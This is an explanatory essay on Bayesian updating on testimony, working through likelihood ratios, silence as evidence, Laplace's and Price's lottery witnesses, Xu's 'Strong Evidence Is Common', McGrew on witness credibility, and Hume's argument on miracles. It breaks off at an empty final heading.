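# Bayesian Updating on Testimony: When Someone's Claim Should Raise or Lower Your Credence

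## How a claim counts as evidence

In philosophy, testimony is any assertion by a person or organisation that a hearer might learn from, whether or not it is made in court. Most of what people believe about history, medicine or distant countries comes from testimony. Bayesian epistemologists, who treat belief as a matter of degree, judge whether a claim is evidence by comparing the probability that you would hear it in this way if it were true with the probability that you would hear it in this way if it were false. If the first probability is higher, the claim is evidence for what the speaker asserts. If the second is higher, it is evidence against it, however sincere the speaker sounds. If the two are equal, the claim gives you no reason to change your credence.

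### The proposition and the telling

Suppose that as you set off for a swim, a neighbour tells you that there are jellyfish in the bay today. Let H be the proposition that there are jellyfish in the bay today, and let E be the event that this neighbour told you so, over the fence, at that moment. You update on E, because E is what you observed. You have not seen any jellyfish, and your neighbour could have told you this whether or not there were any. H and E are easy to confuse when you trust the speaker, because hearing the claim can then seem like observing the fact itself.

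The French mathematician Laplace made the same distinction in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of the 1820 edition of his treatise on probability. He imagined a witness who announces the number on a ticket drawn from an urn. The observed event, he wrote, is "the witness announcing" the number, while it remains a hypothesis that this number was drawn. Similarly, when a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene, jurors have to judge how probable it is that the defendant was there, given that this witness says so, before they can ask how strongly presence at the scene bears on guilt. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* credits the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore with first pointing out that most reasoning from evidence proceeds in stages like these.

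The details of E also matter. The description should include the towel, because a neighbour who wants a quiet beach has more reason to speak to someone carrying a towel than to someone carrying shopping.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Your credence before you take a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and your credence afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) has the example of a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5, which is a 7/12 chance of winning. In odds form the rule is:

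posterior odds = prior odds × (true-report rate ÷ false-report rate)

or, in symbols,

P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)]

The bar means "given that", and ¬H means that H is false. The true-report rate, P(E | H), is the probability that this claim would reach you in this way if it were true. The false-report rate, P(E | ¬H), is the probability that it would reach you in this way if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the true-report rate divided by the false-report rate, and the claim affects your updated credence only through this ratio.

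The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), and P(¬H | E) equals P(¬H) × P(E | ¬H) / P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E), so you don't need to estimate how likely the claim was overall.

If the prior for the jellyfish is 30%, the prior odds are 3 to 7. The 30% and all the rates below are illustrative.

Suppose the neighbour swims most mornings and likes to chat. When there are jellyfish, he tells you so 60% of the time. When there are none, he still reports them 20% of the time, perhaps after seeing a plastic bag drift past. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the posterior odds are 9 to 7, and your credence rises from 30% to about 56%.

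The same claim could instead come from a neighbour who has not been near the water since spring and warns people about jellyfish out of habit, on 40% of days with jellyfish and 40% of days without. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so your credence stays at 30%. He is a randomiser, a source whose reports are unrelated to the truth.

A second neighbour has the first neighbour's rates reversed. He likes an empty beach, so he warns people about jellyfish on 60% of clear days, but on only 20% of jellyfish days, when the beach empties without his help. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, which gives posterior odds of 1 to 7 and lowers your credence that there are jellyfish from 30% to 12.5%. He is an anti-reliable source, meaning he is more likely to assert something when it is false than when it is true, so his warning is mild evidence that the water is clear.

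Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, similarly contrast a speaker the hearer believes is truthful, whose claims raise belief, with one the hearer believes is a liar, whose claims make the opposite seem more likely. But the everyday word "liar" is looser than the formula, because it also covers someone who would tell you the same thing whether or not it was true, and who is therefore only a randomiser. A liar's claim should lower your credence only if he is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true.

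A likelihood ratio above 1 raises a claim's probability but does not necessarily make the claim probable. A ratio of 3 takes a prior of 1% to about 3%, and a prior of 90% to about 96%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes the incremental evidence from a new item from the total evidence for a hypothesis, and attributes the base-rate fallacy, the neglect of the prior, to confusion between the two. Haenni and Hartmann (2005) point out in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* that if your prior is exactly 0 or exactly 1, no number of reports can change it.

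Haenni and Hartmann note that the two rates are on record for many medical tests. Nobody keeps such a record for a neighbour, so they treat a model of a source as a representation of what someone knows about it, which may differ from how the source really behaves. Two people who have had different dealings with the neighbour can therefore hear the same claim, apply the same rule correctly, and end up disagreeing more than they did before.

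### What silence does

If the chatty neighbour's warning would have raised your credence, its absence must lower it. He mentions jellyfish on 60% of the days that have them and 20% of the days that do not, so he doesn't mention them on 40% of days with jellyfish and 80% of days without. The likelihood ratio for silence is therefore 1/2, the posterior odds are 3 to 14, and your credence drops from 30% to about 18%. Silence here includes any response other than the warning, such as a wave or a remark about the water. If you can tell these responses apart, each needs its own pair of rates.

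Before you step outside, you can also work out how likely each outcome is. The probability of the warning is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32%, which leaves 68% for silence. Weighting the two posteriors by these probabilities gives 0.32 × 56.25% + 0.68 × 17.65% = 30%, exactly the prior. Averaged over everything you might observe, your posterior must equal your prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this fact in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and mathematicians know it as the law of total expectation.

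A claim can raise your credence much more than silence lowers it, and the two still average out to your prior because the claim is less likely than the silence. Silence is strong evidence only from someone who would probably have spoken if the claim were true. A taciturn neighbour might mention jellyfish on 6% of the days with them and 2% of the days without. His likelihood ratio is still 3, so his warning still raises your credence from 30% to 56%. But his silence lowers it only to 29%, because he is nearly always silent.

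People break this rule surprisingly often. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Yudkowsky gives an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. At a congressional hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out that Japanese-Americans had so far committed no sabotage. Earl Warren, later the governor of California, replied that this lack was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". If the absence of sabotage were evidence of a hidden network of saboteurs, an act of sabotage would have been evidence against one. Yudkowsky also cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described the reasoning used against them. By that reasoning, if the accused woman ran away, she was guilty, and if she stayed, the devil had detained her.

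### Why the manner of release matters

In the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle modelled on a television game show, the information is certainly true, but what it means still depends on how it came out. One of three doors hides a car, and the other two hide goats. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers you door 2 instead. Most people think switching makes no difference, since doors 1 and 2 began equally likely and both are still in play.

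Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, you pick door 1 and the host opens door 3. They make the usual assumptions that the host always opens a door you did not pick, always shows a goat, and chooses at random when he has a choice. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, so the chance that he opens door 3 is 50%. If it is behind door 2, the chance is 100%, because he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, the chance is zero. He is twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 as if it is behind door 1, so door 2 now has a probability of 2/3 and door 1 has 1/3, and you should switch.

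If the host instead picks one of the other two doors at random, at the risk of exposing the car, and happens to open door 3 and reveal a goat, you have seen exactly what you saw before. But the chance of seeing it was 50% whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so switching gains you nothing.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern discuss a related puzzle in which the information comes from what someone says. The authorities will execute two of three prisoners, a, b and c. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names c. If a updates only on the fact that c will die, he lowers his credence that he will be executed from 2/3 to 1/2. But he would have done the same had the jailer named b, and conservation of expected evidence rules out a credence that falls whichever answer he gets. He needs to know the jailer's protocol, the rule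 that determines what the jailer would say in each circumstance. If the jailer picks at random when both b and c are to die, a's chance of execution stays at 2/3. If the jailer never names c when he can avoid it, the answer "c" means that b will live and a will certainly die.

Hearing a fact from someone is equivalent to discovering it yourself only if the speaker was equally likely to tell you in every situation where the fact holds. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it rarely holds.

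Ordinary remarks can mislead in the same way. In *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982) examined puzzles in which you learn that at least one member of a pair has some property, and stressed the importance of finding out how the information was obtained. Suppose a mother of two tells you she has a son. If you had asked whether she had any boys, the chance that both children are boys is 1/3. If she had instead picked one of her children at random to talk about, the chance is 1/2, because a mother of two boys was twice as likely to mention a son as a mother of a boy and a girl.

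### What "false" covers

So far the false-report rate has been a single figure. In practice a false claim can have several quite different histories. If the bay is clear and the neighbour tells you that there are jellyfish, he may have made an honest mistake, or he may be lying, joking or selling something. Each of these stories has its own probability of producing the claim, and the false-report rate is their average, weighted by how probable each story is if H is false:

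P(E | ¬H) = Σ P(story | ¬H) × P(E | story, ¬H)

The following made-up figures yield the 20% of the chatty neighbour.

| If the bay is clear, the neighbour… | Probability of the story | Chance that he claims jellyfish | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows it is clear and is honest | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| has mistaken a plastic bag for a jellyfish | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| wants the beach to himself | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
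| sells tickets for the indoor pool | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| is in a joking mood | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| **All stories** | **100%** | | **20%** |

Laplace did this sorting for his witness at the urn. He combined the probability that the witness is not trying to deceive with the probability that the witness is not himself deceived, which gave four cases: honest and right, honest and mistaken, deceitful and right about the facts, and deceitful and mistaken. He then weighted the probability of the announcement in each case by the probability of the case. A witness who is both deceitful and mistaken can announce the true number by accident, so the true-report rate is an average over cases too. Laplace also assumed that a deceiver has no motive to choose one ticket over another. He admitted that this might not hold, and that it would be very difficult to include such particulars in a formula.

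Motive is often the detail that matters most. Suppose you find out that the neighbour does sell pool tickets. That explanation now gets all the weight, so the false-report rate rises from 20% to 90%. The true-report rate changes too, because a ticket seller has just as much reason to mention jellyfish when they are there. If that rate is also 90%, the ratio is 1 and the warning gives no evidence either way, even on a day when it is true. The ratio can fall below 1 if the people with the least to offer are the keenest to make the claim, as can happen with advertised testimonials.

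The claim also shifts your credence among the stories, so you can learn about a source's reliability from what the source says. Before the neighbour spoke, your credence that the bay was clear and he was selling tickets was 0.7 × 5%, or 3.5%. Afterwards it is nearly 10%, even though your credence in the jellyfish has also risen.

Leaving out a story makes the false-report rate wrong, usually too low. A hearer who doesn't consider that the neighbour might have tickets to sell, or might want the beach to himself, will spread the probability over the other three rows and get a false-report rate of about 12%. The same warning then brings that hearer's credence to 68% instead of 56%.

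## A stranger's name and a reported lottery number

Suppose a stranger tells you that his name is Mark Xu. Very few people have that name, so your credence that he had it was close to zero a moment earlier, yet you now believe him on his word alone. Mark Xu uses his own name as the example in his essay *Strong Evidence Is Common*. He puts the prior odds that someone has his name at 1 to 1,000,000, which he considers generous, and guesses that a person who had just heard him say it would accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's licence read "Mark Xu". Moving from the first odds to the second requires a likelihood ratio of 20,000,000.

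Xu also gave this ratio as roughly 24 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. He thought strong evidence was common, and his other examples include a Wikipedia page that names a country's capital and a person who tells you he can juggle. He suspected that people who apply Bayes' rule explicitly may end up with probabilities too close to 50%.

### Where the twenty million comes from

Someone called Mark Xu will nearly always say so if you ask, so the true-report rate is close to 1. The false-report rate is the chance that someone with a different name would say "Mark Xu". It is tiny because few people give a name that differs from the one on their licence, and those who do have a huge number of names to choose from. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of strangers give such a name and that one in a million of those names is "Mark Xu". The false-report rate is then one in 20 million.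 With a true-report rate of 95%, the likelihood ratio is 19 million and your credence ends up at about 95%, close to the odds in Xu's bet.

A more common name can be less believable. Say that one man in 10,000 is called John Smith, but one false name in 500 is "John Smith", because it comes to mind first. The false-report rate is now one in 10,000, so the likelihood ratio is only 9,500. Although the prior is a hundred times higher than it was for Mark Xu, your credence that the stranger is John Smith reaches only 49%.

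### Objections to Xu's argument

Several of Xu's readers suspected a flaw in his argument. Duncan Sabien called it a drastic oversimplification to say that a mere assertion provides 24 bits of evidence. Rob Bensinger replied that if you accept the prior and the posterior, the strength of the evidence follows from them. Ronny Fernandez then asked Sabien which of the two he disputed, which is the right question because there is nothing else in the calculation to dispute.

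The posterior is easier to dispute, because many people go by a name that is not on their licence. One commenter said he would happily bet against many of the people who introduce themselves as Mark Xu. Offering a bet also changes the evidence. If a man gives his name and then offers to bet you that his licence shows a different one, the offer is evidence that it does, because people with such licences are especially likely to make it.

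Another commenter pointed out that he would have been suspicious if Xu had called himself Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. He borrowed the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are merely unlikely and claims that are "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10^68. You would doubt the shuffle if you dealt the cards in perfect order, because an unshuffled deck would explain it, but not if you dealt an ordinary-looking jumble. Similarly, a joker is far more likely to pick the name of a famous statesman than the name Mark Xu. A fishy claim has a high false-report rate, and a claim can be extremely unlikely without being fishy.

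Marcello Herreshoff thought that huge likelihood ratios mostly occur when evidence makes an improbable hypothesis worth considering, and much less often when it makes a plausible hypothesis nearly certain. Seeing a driver's licence can easily raise your credence that a stranger has a particular name from one in a million to 95%. But if one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forgery of somebody else's licence, inspecting the licence can't raise your credence above 99.9%.

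Satvik Beri, who works in data science, warned that people also become overconfident by adding up many small pieces of evidence without accounting for the correlations between them. If the stranger introduces himself as Mark Xu to the next guest too, you learn very little, because a man using a false name would stick to it. Beri's own example was trading. Xu had suggested that evidence of 200 to 1 would make you 50% sure of being among the top 1% of traders (about 100 to 1 is enough), and that such evidence might be easy to get. One reader thought a year of excellent returns would do. Beri disagreed, because markets stay in one regime for long periods. A strategy that suits the regime will look good all year, so twelve good months are much weaker evidence than twelve independent observations.

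### Price's newspaper

The argument that a weak source can establish a very improbable fact is much older than Xu's essay. In 1767 Richard Price, the Welsh minister who had prepared Thomas Bayes's work on probability for publication, used it against David Hume's essay on miracles. Price pointed out that any particular lottery result is extremely improbable, yet people accept it on the most ordinary testimony. If improbability were enough to discredit testimony, nobody could learn from a newspaper which ticket had won.

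Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper that prints the right winning number 99% of the time reports that ticket 482,913 won. If that ticket did win, the chance of this report is 99%. If another ticket won, the newspaper must make a mistake, which has a 1% chance, and the mistake must produce 482,913 out of 999,999 possible wrong numbers. The chance of this report is then 1% divided by 999,999, or about one in 100 million, so the likelihood ratio is about 99 million. Since the prior odds are 1 to 999,999, the posterior odds are 99 to 1, and your credence is 99%.

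The size of the lottery has dropped out. With n equally likely tickets and a source that is right with probability r, the calculation is:

posterior odds = [1 ÷ (n − 1)] × [r × (n − 1) ÷ (1 − r)] = r ÷ (1 − r)

Adding tickets makes each result less probable, but it also means there are more wrong numbers the newspaper could print, and the two effects cancel exactly. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, notes that Condorcet missed this in 1783, when he took the false-report rate to be 1 minus the true-report rate. On his assumption, the newspaper's false-report rate would be 1%, the likelihood ratio would be 99, and your credence in the printed result would be one in 10,000.

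Mistakes needn't be completely random for this to work. Laplace remarked that a witness more easily confuses tickets that resemble each other, and a printer is more likely to get one digit wrong than all six. After reading 482,913, you should give most of the remaining 1% to the 54 numbers that differ from it in a single digit. But every number has 54 such neighbours, so misprints don't make any number more likely to be printed than another, and your credence in 482,913 is still 99%.

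### "My ticket won"

Suppose that a friend who bought one ticket in the same lottery tells you that it won. The prior is again one in a million. Assume that he is certain to tell you if he has won, and that one loser in a thousand also claims to have won, either as a joke or because he has misread the ticket. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, which is strong evidence by most standards, but the posterior odds are only about 1 to 1,000.

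| Report | Prior | True-report rate | False-report rate | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper: ticket 482,913 won | 1 in a million | 99% | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| Friend: "my ticket won" (1 loser in 1,000 says so) | 1 in a million | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Friend: "my ticket won" (1 loser in a million says so) | 1 in a million | 100% | 1 in a million | 50% |

The newspaper is wrong 1% of the time, while only 0.1% of losing ticket holders falsely claim to have won. But the newspaper's mistakes are spread over almost a million numbers, while every loser who falsely claims to have won makes the same claim as your friend. Your friend would need to be as careful as the third row assumes just to bring you to even odds.

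Price knew that the argument depended on this. He said that we would believe at once that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but would hesitate if we heard that it was number 1, although the two are equally probable. He also imagined a group of people who bet, before the drawing, that a particular number will come up first. They will doubt a report that it did if it comes from someone who knows about the bet, but believe the same report from a stranger who doesn't. Someone who knows about the bet might name that number for fun, while the stranger would have no reason to name it unless it had been drawn.

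In his popular essay on probability, Laplace calculated how much such an interest matters. An urn holds 1,000 numbered tickets, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten says that number 79 came out. If he is equally likely to name any wrong number when he lies, the probability that he is right is 9/10. If he has bet on 79 and names it in one lie out of nine, the probability falls to 9/120, or 7.5%. Laplace noticed that the bet also makes the witness more likely to tell the truth when 79 does come out. Even if he always told the truth in that case, the probability would rise only to 10/121, a little over 8%.

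### When there are only two possible reports

In Laplace's next example, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness says that the white ball was drawn. This draw is as improbable as drawing ticket 79 was, at one in a thousand, and the witness is just as truthful, but the probability that he is right is 9/1008, less than 1%.

The witness can now make only two reports. When a black ball comes out and he lies, he has to say "white", so his 10% error rate all goes to that one false report instead of being divided among 999 wrong numbers. The likelihood ratio is 9 however many black balls the urn holds. With a million balls, only one of them white, the probability that he is right when he says "white" drops to about one in 111,000. Laplace's general formula gives the probability that the white ball came out as q ÷ [q + (1 − q)(n − 1)], where q is the probability that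 the witness speaks the truth and n is the number of balls. This shrinks towards zero as n grows unless q is exactly 1.

Price considered a witness whose senses deceive him one time in ten and who says that someone took a black ball from a heap in the dark. He wrongly thought the report would give odds of 9 to 1 that the ball was black, whether the heap held 67 white balls and 33 black ones or 99 white balls and one black one. By Laplace's formula, the probability in the second case is only 1/12. Owen (1987), in *Hume versus Price on miracles and prior probabilities*, distinguishes the reliability of the witness, which is the probability that he says "black" if the ball is black, from the credibility of the testimony, which is the probability that the ball is black if he says so. In the numbered lottery the two are equal, so they are easy to confuse, but in the heap with one black ball they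 are 90% and about 8%.

Many everyday questions are like the urn. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's essay, gives the example of someone answering "no" to the question "Are you evil?" The prior odds of evil in the example are 1 to 10, and the answer provides at most about one bit of evidence. An evil person can only say yes or no, and would mostly give the same answer as everybody else. "What is your name?" has a million possible answers, so the true one is much harder to give by accident or by lying.

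### A hundred coin tosses

In a 2007 discussion on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, a commenter took the numbers to an extreme. Someone tosses a fair coin 100 times and reads out the whole sequence of heads and tails. The prior probability of any particular sequence is 2^-100, or less than one in 10^30. Suppose you think that the speaker has only a 50% chance of reporting the sequence truthfully and correctly. If you have no idea which sequences he would favour when he gets it wrong, the chance of hearing this particular report is also 2^-100. Bayes' rule then gives

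P(sequence | report) = (2^-100 × 0.5) ÷ 2^-100 = 0.5

so a thoroughly mediocre witness has supplied evidence of about 10^30 to 1. The commenter added that a report of 100 heads would be different, because people who make up a result may well choose that one. If one speaker in 10,000 would falsely claim 100 heads, the same formula leaves you with a credence of about 4 in 10^27. This assumes you are certain that the coin is fair. If you are not, a two-headed coin quickly becomes the best explanation of a claim that turns out to be true.

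Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about when the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence applies. Yudkowsky thought it applied when a claim had a very low prior. Hanson thought it applied when people too easily make claims more extreme than their evidence justifies. His *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* compares the two ideas using a speaker who has a noisy signal about the size of the next disaster and is rewarded for both accuracy and attention. The hearer should mark the claim down once because attention rewards exaggeration, and again because large disasters are rarer than small ones and the speaker is not perfectly rational. Hanson believed that the first correction is larger in practice, but he admitted that he had not shown it. The coin tosses favour his side to some extent, since a prior of 2^-100 is no obstacle to believing a report until there is a reason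 to expect one false report more than another. But Yudkowsky's side can't be dismissed, since in the urn example the false-report rate stays at 10% and the claim becomes less credible only because its prior falls.

### When an improbable report counts against the witness

It seems natural to trust a witness less after he tells you something improbable. The philosopher Robert Fogelin called this the "reverse method" of evaluating testimony, and argued that a sufficiently improbable story discredits whoever tells it. McGrew tested the idea by calculating how a report affects the witness's credibility, meaning the probability that he is speaking truly on this occasion.

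In her first example, a witness announces the winner of a fair lottery with 100 tickets, and the probability that he will speak truly is 75%. He says that ticket 1 won. The chance that he would name ticket 1 is 1% whether he is speaking truly or falsely, so his credibility remains at 75%. The likelihood ratio for ticket 1 is 0.75 ÷ (0.25/99), or 297, which raises its probability from 1% to 75%. After the report, the probability that he spoke truly must equal the probability that ticket 1 won, because he spoke truly if and only if ticket 1 won. The two become equal here because the probability that ticket 1 won rises, not because the witness's credibility falls, as Fogelin assumed.

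McGrew then loads the lottery so that ticket 1 has a 75% chance of winning and the other 99 tickets each have a 1 in 396 chance. The witness says that ticket 2 won, which he would do about 0.25% of the time if he were speaking truly and about 1% of the time if he were not. His report therefore lowers his credibility from 75% to 43%, even though it raises the probability that ticket 2 won from 0.25% to 43%.

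McGrew calls the result in the fair lottery improbable "by specificity", and the result in the loaded one improbable "by type", meaning less probable than the alternatives. She compares a neighbour walking a collie named Daisy, an event that is improbable only because it is so detailed, with a neighbour walking an elephant named Daisy. She thinks miracles are more like the elephant, so the lottery analogy that Price and others used to defend them is imperfect.

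This distinction does not cover McGrew's third example. The lottery is fair again, but the witness's brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened to harm her if she doesn't announce it. She tells the truth 85% of the time if ticket 1 wins and 75% of the time otherwise. When another ticket wins, 40% of her false reports name ticket 1. If she announces ticket 1, her credibility falls from 75% to 8%, although ticket 1 was as likely to win as any other. If she announces ticket 2, against her interest, her credibility rises to 83%.

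A more general test follows from McGrew's formulas. If a witness is equally truthful whatever happens, the chance that a true report from him will be of a particular event is the prior probability of that event. His report of the event therefore lowers his credibility when this prior is smaller than the chance that a false report from him would be the same one. In the fair lottery both chances are 1%, so the report leaves his credibility unchanged. People almost never meet elephants on walks, but elephants appear in a noticeable share of invented stories about walks, so a report of meeting one lowers the witness's credibility.

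The test also shows how the wording of a report can matter. A reviewer asked McGrew about a fair lottery in which tickets 1 to 98 are blue and tickets 99 and 100 are red. She replies that a witness who says "ticket 99 won" loses no credibility, because he is naming one of a hundred equally probable numbers. You should then be 75% sure that a red ticket won. But if he can only answer "red" or "blue", and is still right 75% of the time, the probability that a red ticket won is only about 6% when he says "red". The more detailed report is more convincing because he has many more ways to get it wrong.

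Fogelin's own example was Henry, who tells one mildly surprising story after another about the celebrities he has met. In an earlier paper, *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew argues that Henry loses credibility because the stories are independent of each other. Each story supports only one meeting, but all of them support the hypothesis that he is a liar. For illustration, suppose that an honest acquaintance has a true celebrity story to tell on one evening in 50, and that one acquaintance in 100 invents a story every evening. The probability that Henry is honest is 66% after one story, 4% after stories on two evenings, and below 0.1% after three. A single report of an improbable event lacks this accumulation of independent stories, so Henry's case does not support the reverse method.

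McGrew names two weaknesses in her models. First, her witnesses have to speak, whereas real people can keep quiet, as reluctant liars often do. If the witness in the fair lottery kept quiet four out of five times when he would otherwise speak falsely, his false reports would drop from 25% to 5%, and his report that ticket 1 won would raise its probability to 94% instead of 75%. Second, she counts the false stories a witness could tell. A lottery has exactly 99, but nobody can count the false things a neighbour might say about a walk, so you have to estimate directly how often people who have not met an elephant say that they have.

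## A reported miracle and a reported experiment on telepathy

David Hume wanted an argument that would deal with reports of miracles without anyone having to investigate each one. He published it in 1748 as *Of Miracles*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. He defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, and he held that our evidence for a law of nature is uniform experience. Lead has always fallen when people let go of it, and in Hume's view nobody had ever seen a dead man come back to life. A healthy man's sudden death is unusual, but it isn't a miracle, because people have often seen it happen.

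Experience is also our only reason to trust witnesses, since we have usually found that what they tell us is true. When a witness reports a miracle, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of nature, and Hume thought that a wise person goes with the stronger. His maxim is that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. If someone claimed to have seen a dead man restored to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that the witness was lying or mistaken, or that the event had happened, and he would reject whichever was the greater miracle.

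### The maxim in odds form

Let M be the proposition that the miracle happened, and E the event that this witness told you so. The testimony makes the miracle more probable than not if

P(M) × P(E | M) > P(¬M) × P(E | ¬M)

The left side is the probability that the miracle happened and you hear about it from this witness. The right side is the probability that it did not happen and you hear the same story. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio must be greater than the odds against the miracle.

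Suppose, for illustration, that your prior for a miracle is one in a billion, and that the witness is a million times more likely to tell you about it if it happened than if it did not. The posterior odds are about 1 to 1,000, so your credence is about 0.1%. A likelihood ratio of a million is much higher than most testimony achieves, yet you would still be almost sure that the story is false. You would need a ratio of a billion to reach even odds.

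Hume added that the stronger side gives us only the assurance that remains "after deducting the inferior". This subtraction makes sense with logarithms, but not with the probabilities themselves. If you count each factor of ten as one unit, the testimony in the example weighs six units and the case against the miracle weighs nine, which leaves three units against the miracle, or odds of 1,000 to 1.

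### Objections to Hume

The philosopher of science John Earman attacked the essay in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), calling it largely unoriginal and almost worthless where it was original. According to Peter Millican's *Hume, miracles, and probabilities*, a reply to the book, Earman considers the first half of the maxim trivial and the second half, about deducting the inferior, nonsensical. The charge of triviality is fair if the maxim means only the inequality above, because the maxim is then just the rule that you should believe whatever is more probable than not, all things considered. Nobody disputes that rule, and it does not help anyone work out which side is more probable.

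Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, thinks Hume meant us to weigh testimony in two steps. We first judge how probable it is that testimony of this kind would be false, given the number of witnesses, their character and their manner of speaking, but ignoring what they report. We then compare that probability with the prior probability of the event.

This version has some content, but it can give the wrong answer because it leaves out the chance that the witness would report a real event. Stephen Nygaard, writing for the Secular Web, also finds that the maxim is invalid when it uses the miracle's unconditional probability. Suppose an event has a prior of one in 1,000, and the chance of hearing a false report of it is one in 5,000. The false report is then one-fifth as probable as the event. But if the witness would have told you about a real event only 10% of the time, your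 credence after hearing the report should be only about 33%.

Price objected that testimony is false only because the witness intends to deceive or has been deceived, not because the event is improbable. He therefore thought that whatever a witness reports is as probable as the witness is reliable. The lottery and the heap of coloured balls showed that this is right in some cases and badly wrong in others. Millican points out that Price and Hume both assume that each kind of testimony has its own probability of being true, independent of the event. Hume weighs this probability against the improbability of the event, while Price takes it as the probability that the event happened.

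Millican uses the example of a newspaper to show that no such probability exists. The newspaper reports a daily draw with four possible results, some much rarer than others, and when it makes a mistake it is equally likely to print any of the three wrong results. If it is right 99% of the time and the rarest result comes up once in 100,000 draws, a report of that result is true only about 0.3% of the time, although the same newspaper is almost always right when it reports the most common result. Hume was therefore correct that testimony for a rarer event is less credible. But his maxim requires an error rate below one in 100,000 before you believe the report, while a rate below about three in 100,000 is enough, because the newspaper's errors are divided among three results.

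| What the source reports | Prior of the event | Highest error rate the maxim allows | Highest error rate that gives even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, like a medical test | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One of four results | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| One of a million lottery tickets | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 |

Millican credits Hume with recognising what we now call the base-rate fallacy. Hume's maxim is exactly right for a yes-or-no report but far too strict for a report of a lottery result. Most miracle reports are closer to the yes-or-no case, because people who invent miracles have a fairly short list of popular ones to choose from.

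Earman's other main target is the claim that uniform experience amounts to a proof. If a million falling pieces of lead made it certain that the next one would fall, the prior of a hovering piece would be zero, and no testimony could raise it. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, quotes Earman's complaint that Hume's proof is little more than a dogmatic assumption. Bayesians usually give exceptions a probability above zero. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened in all n trials so far, the chance that it won't happen in the next is 1/(n + 2). After a million falls, that is about one in a million, which is low enough to make you doubt a story about hovering lead, but testimony can overcome it.

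Earman argues that an account of evidence must allow for the possibility that testimony could establish a resurrection or a UFO landing, and must also explain why actual reports of them deserve little credence. Hume discussed a case that tests the first requirement. An Indian prince refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost, and Hume said that the prince "reasoned justly" even though the accounts were true. Hume's judgment was reasonable, because someone who has only seen liquid water should have a low prior for solid water, even though solid water exists. The prince would have been mistaken only if he had kept refusing however many independent travellers described ice to him.

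### Hume's defenders and the second half of the essay

Robert Fogelin, whose "reverse method" McGrew criticised, replied to Earman and others in *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* (2003). He denies that Hume said no testimony could establish a miracle. Hume's text supports him, because Hume describes one proof opposing another and says that the stronger must prevail. If the prior of a miracle were zero, testimony could never prevail. Keith Parsons, in an essay for the Secular Web, adds that Hume's target was miracles that serve as the foundation of a religion, and that Hume accepted that testimony might establish other events contrary to the usual course of nature.

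On Hume's ignorance of probability theory, Debunking Christianity's *In Defense of David Hume* (2018) points out that Bayes's essay appeared in 1763, fifteen years after Hume's. Hume read and admired Price's 1767 reply but didn't revise his argument in later editions. The post takes this as a sign that he considered Bayes irrelevant, though he may just have had no answer.

Fogelin also insists that the first part of the essay is incomplete without the second, in which Hume considered the people who report miracles. Hume said that no miracle in history had enough witnesses who were educated, honest and certain to suffer if they were exposed. He also thought that people enjoy surprise and wonder, and he gave the example of country towns, where two young people of the same rank can't meet twice without the whole neighbourhood saying they will marry. Religious people, he added, may tell a story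 they know is false for the sake of a holy cause.

The first part of the essay is about the prior and the second is about the false-report rate. The marriage rumours show that these are separate matters. A marriage is not improbable, but the rumours are unreliable because people like spreading them. In the billion-to-one example, suppose that one person in a million would tell you the story if it were false, and that anyone who had seen the miracle would tell you. If the love of wonder raises the false-report rate to one in 10,000, the likelihood ratio drops from a million to 10,000, and your credence drops from 0.1% to 0.001%.

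### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

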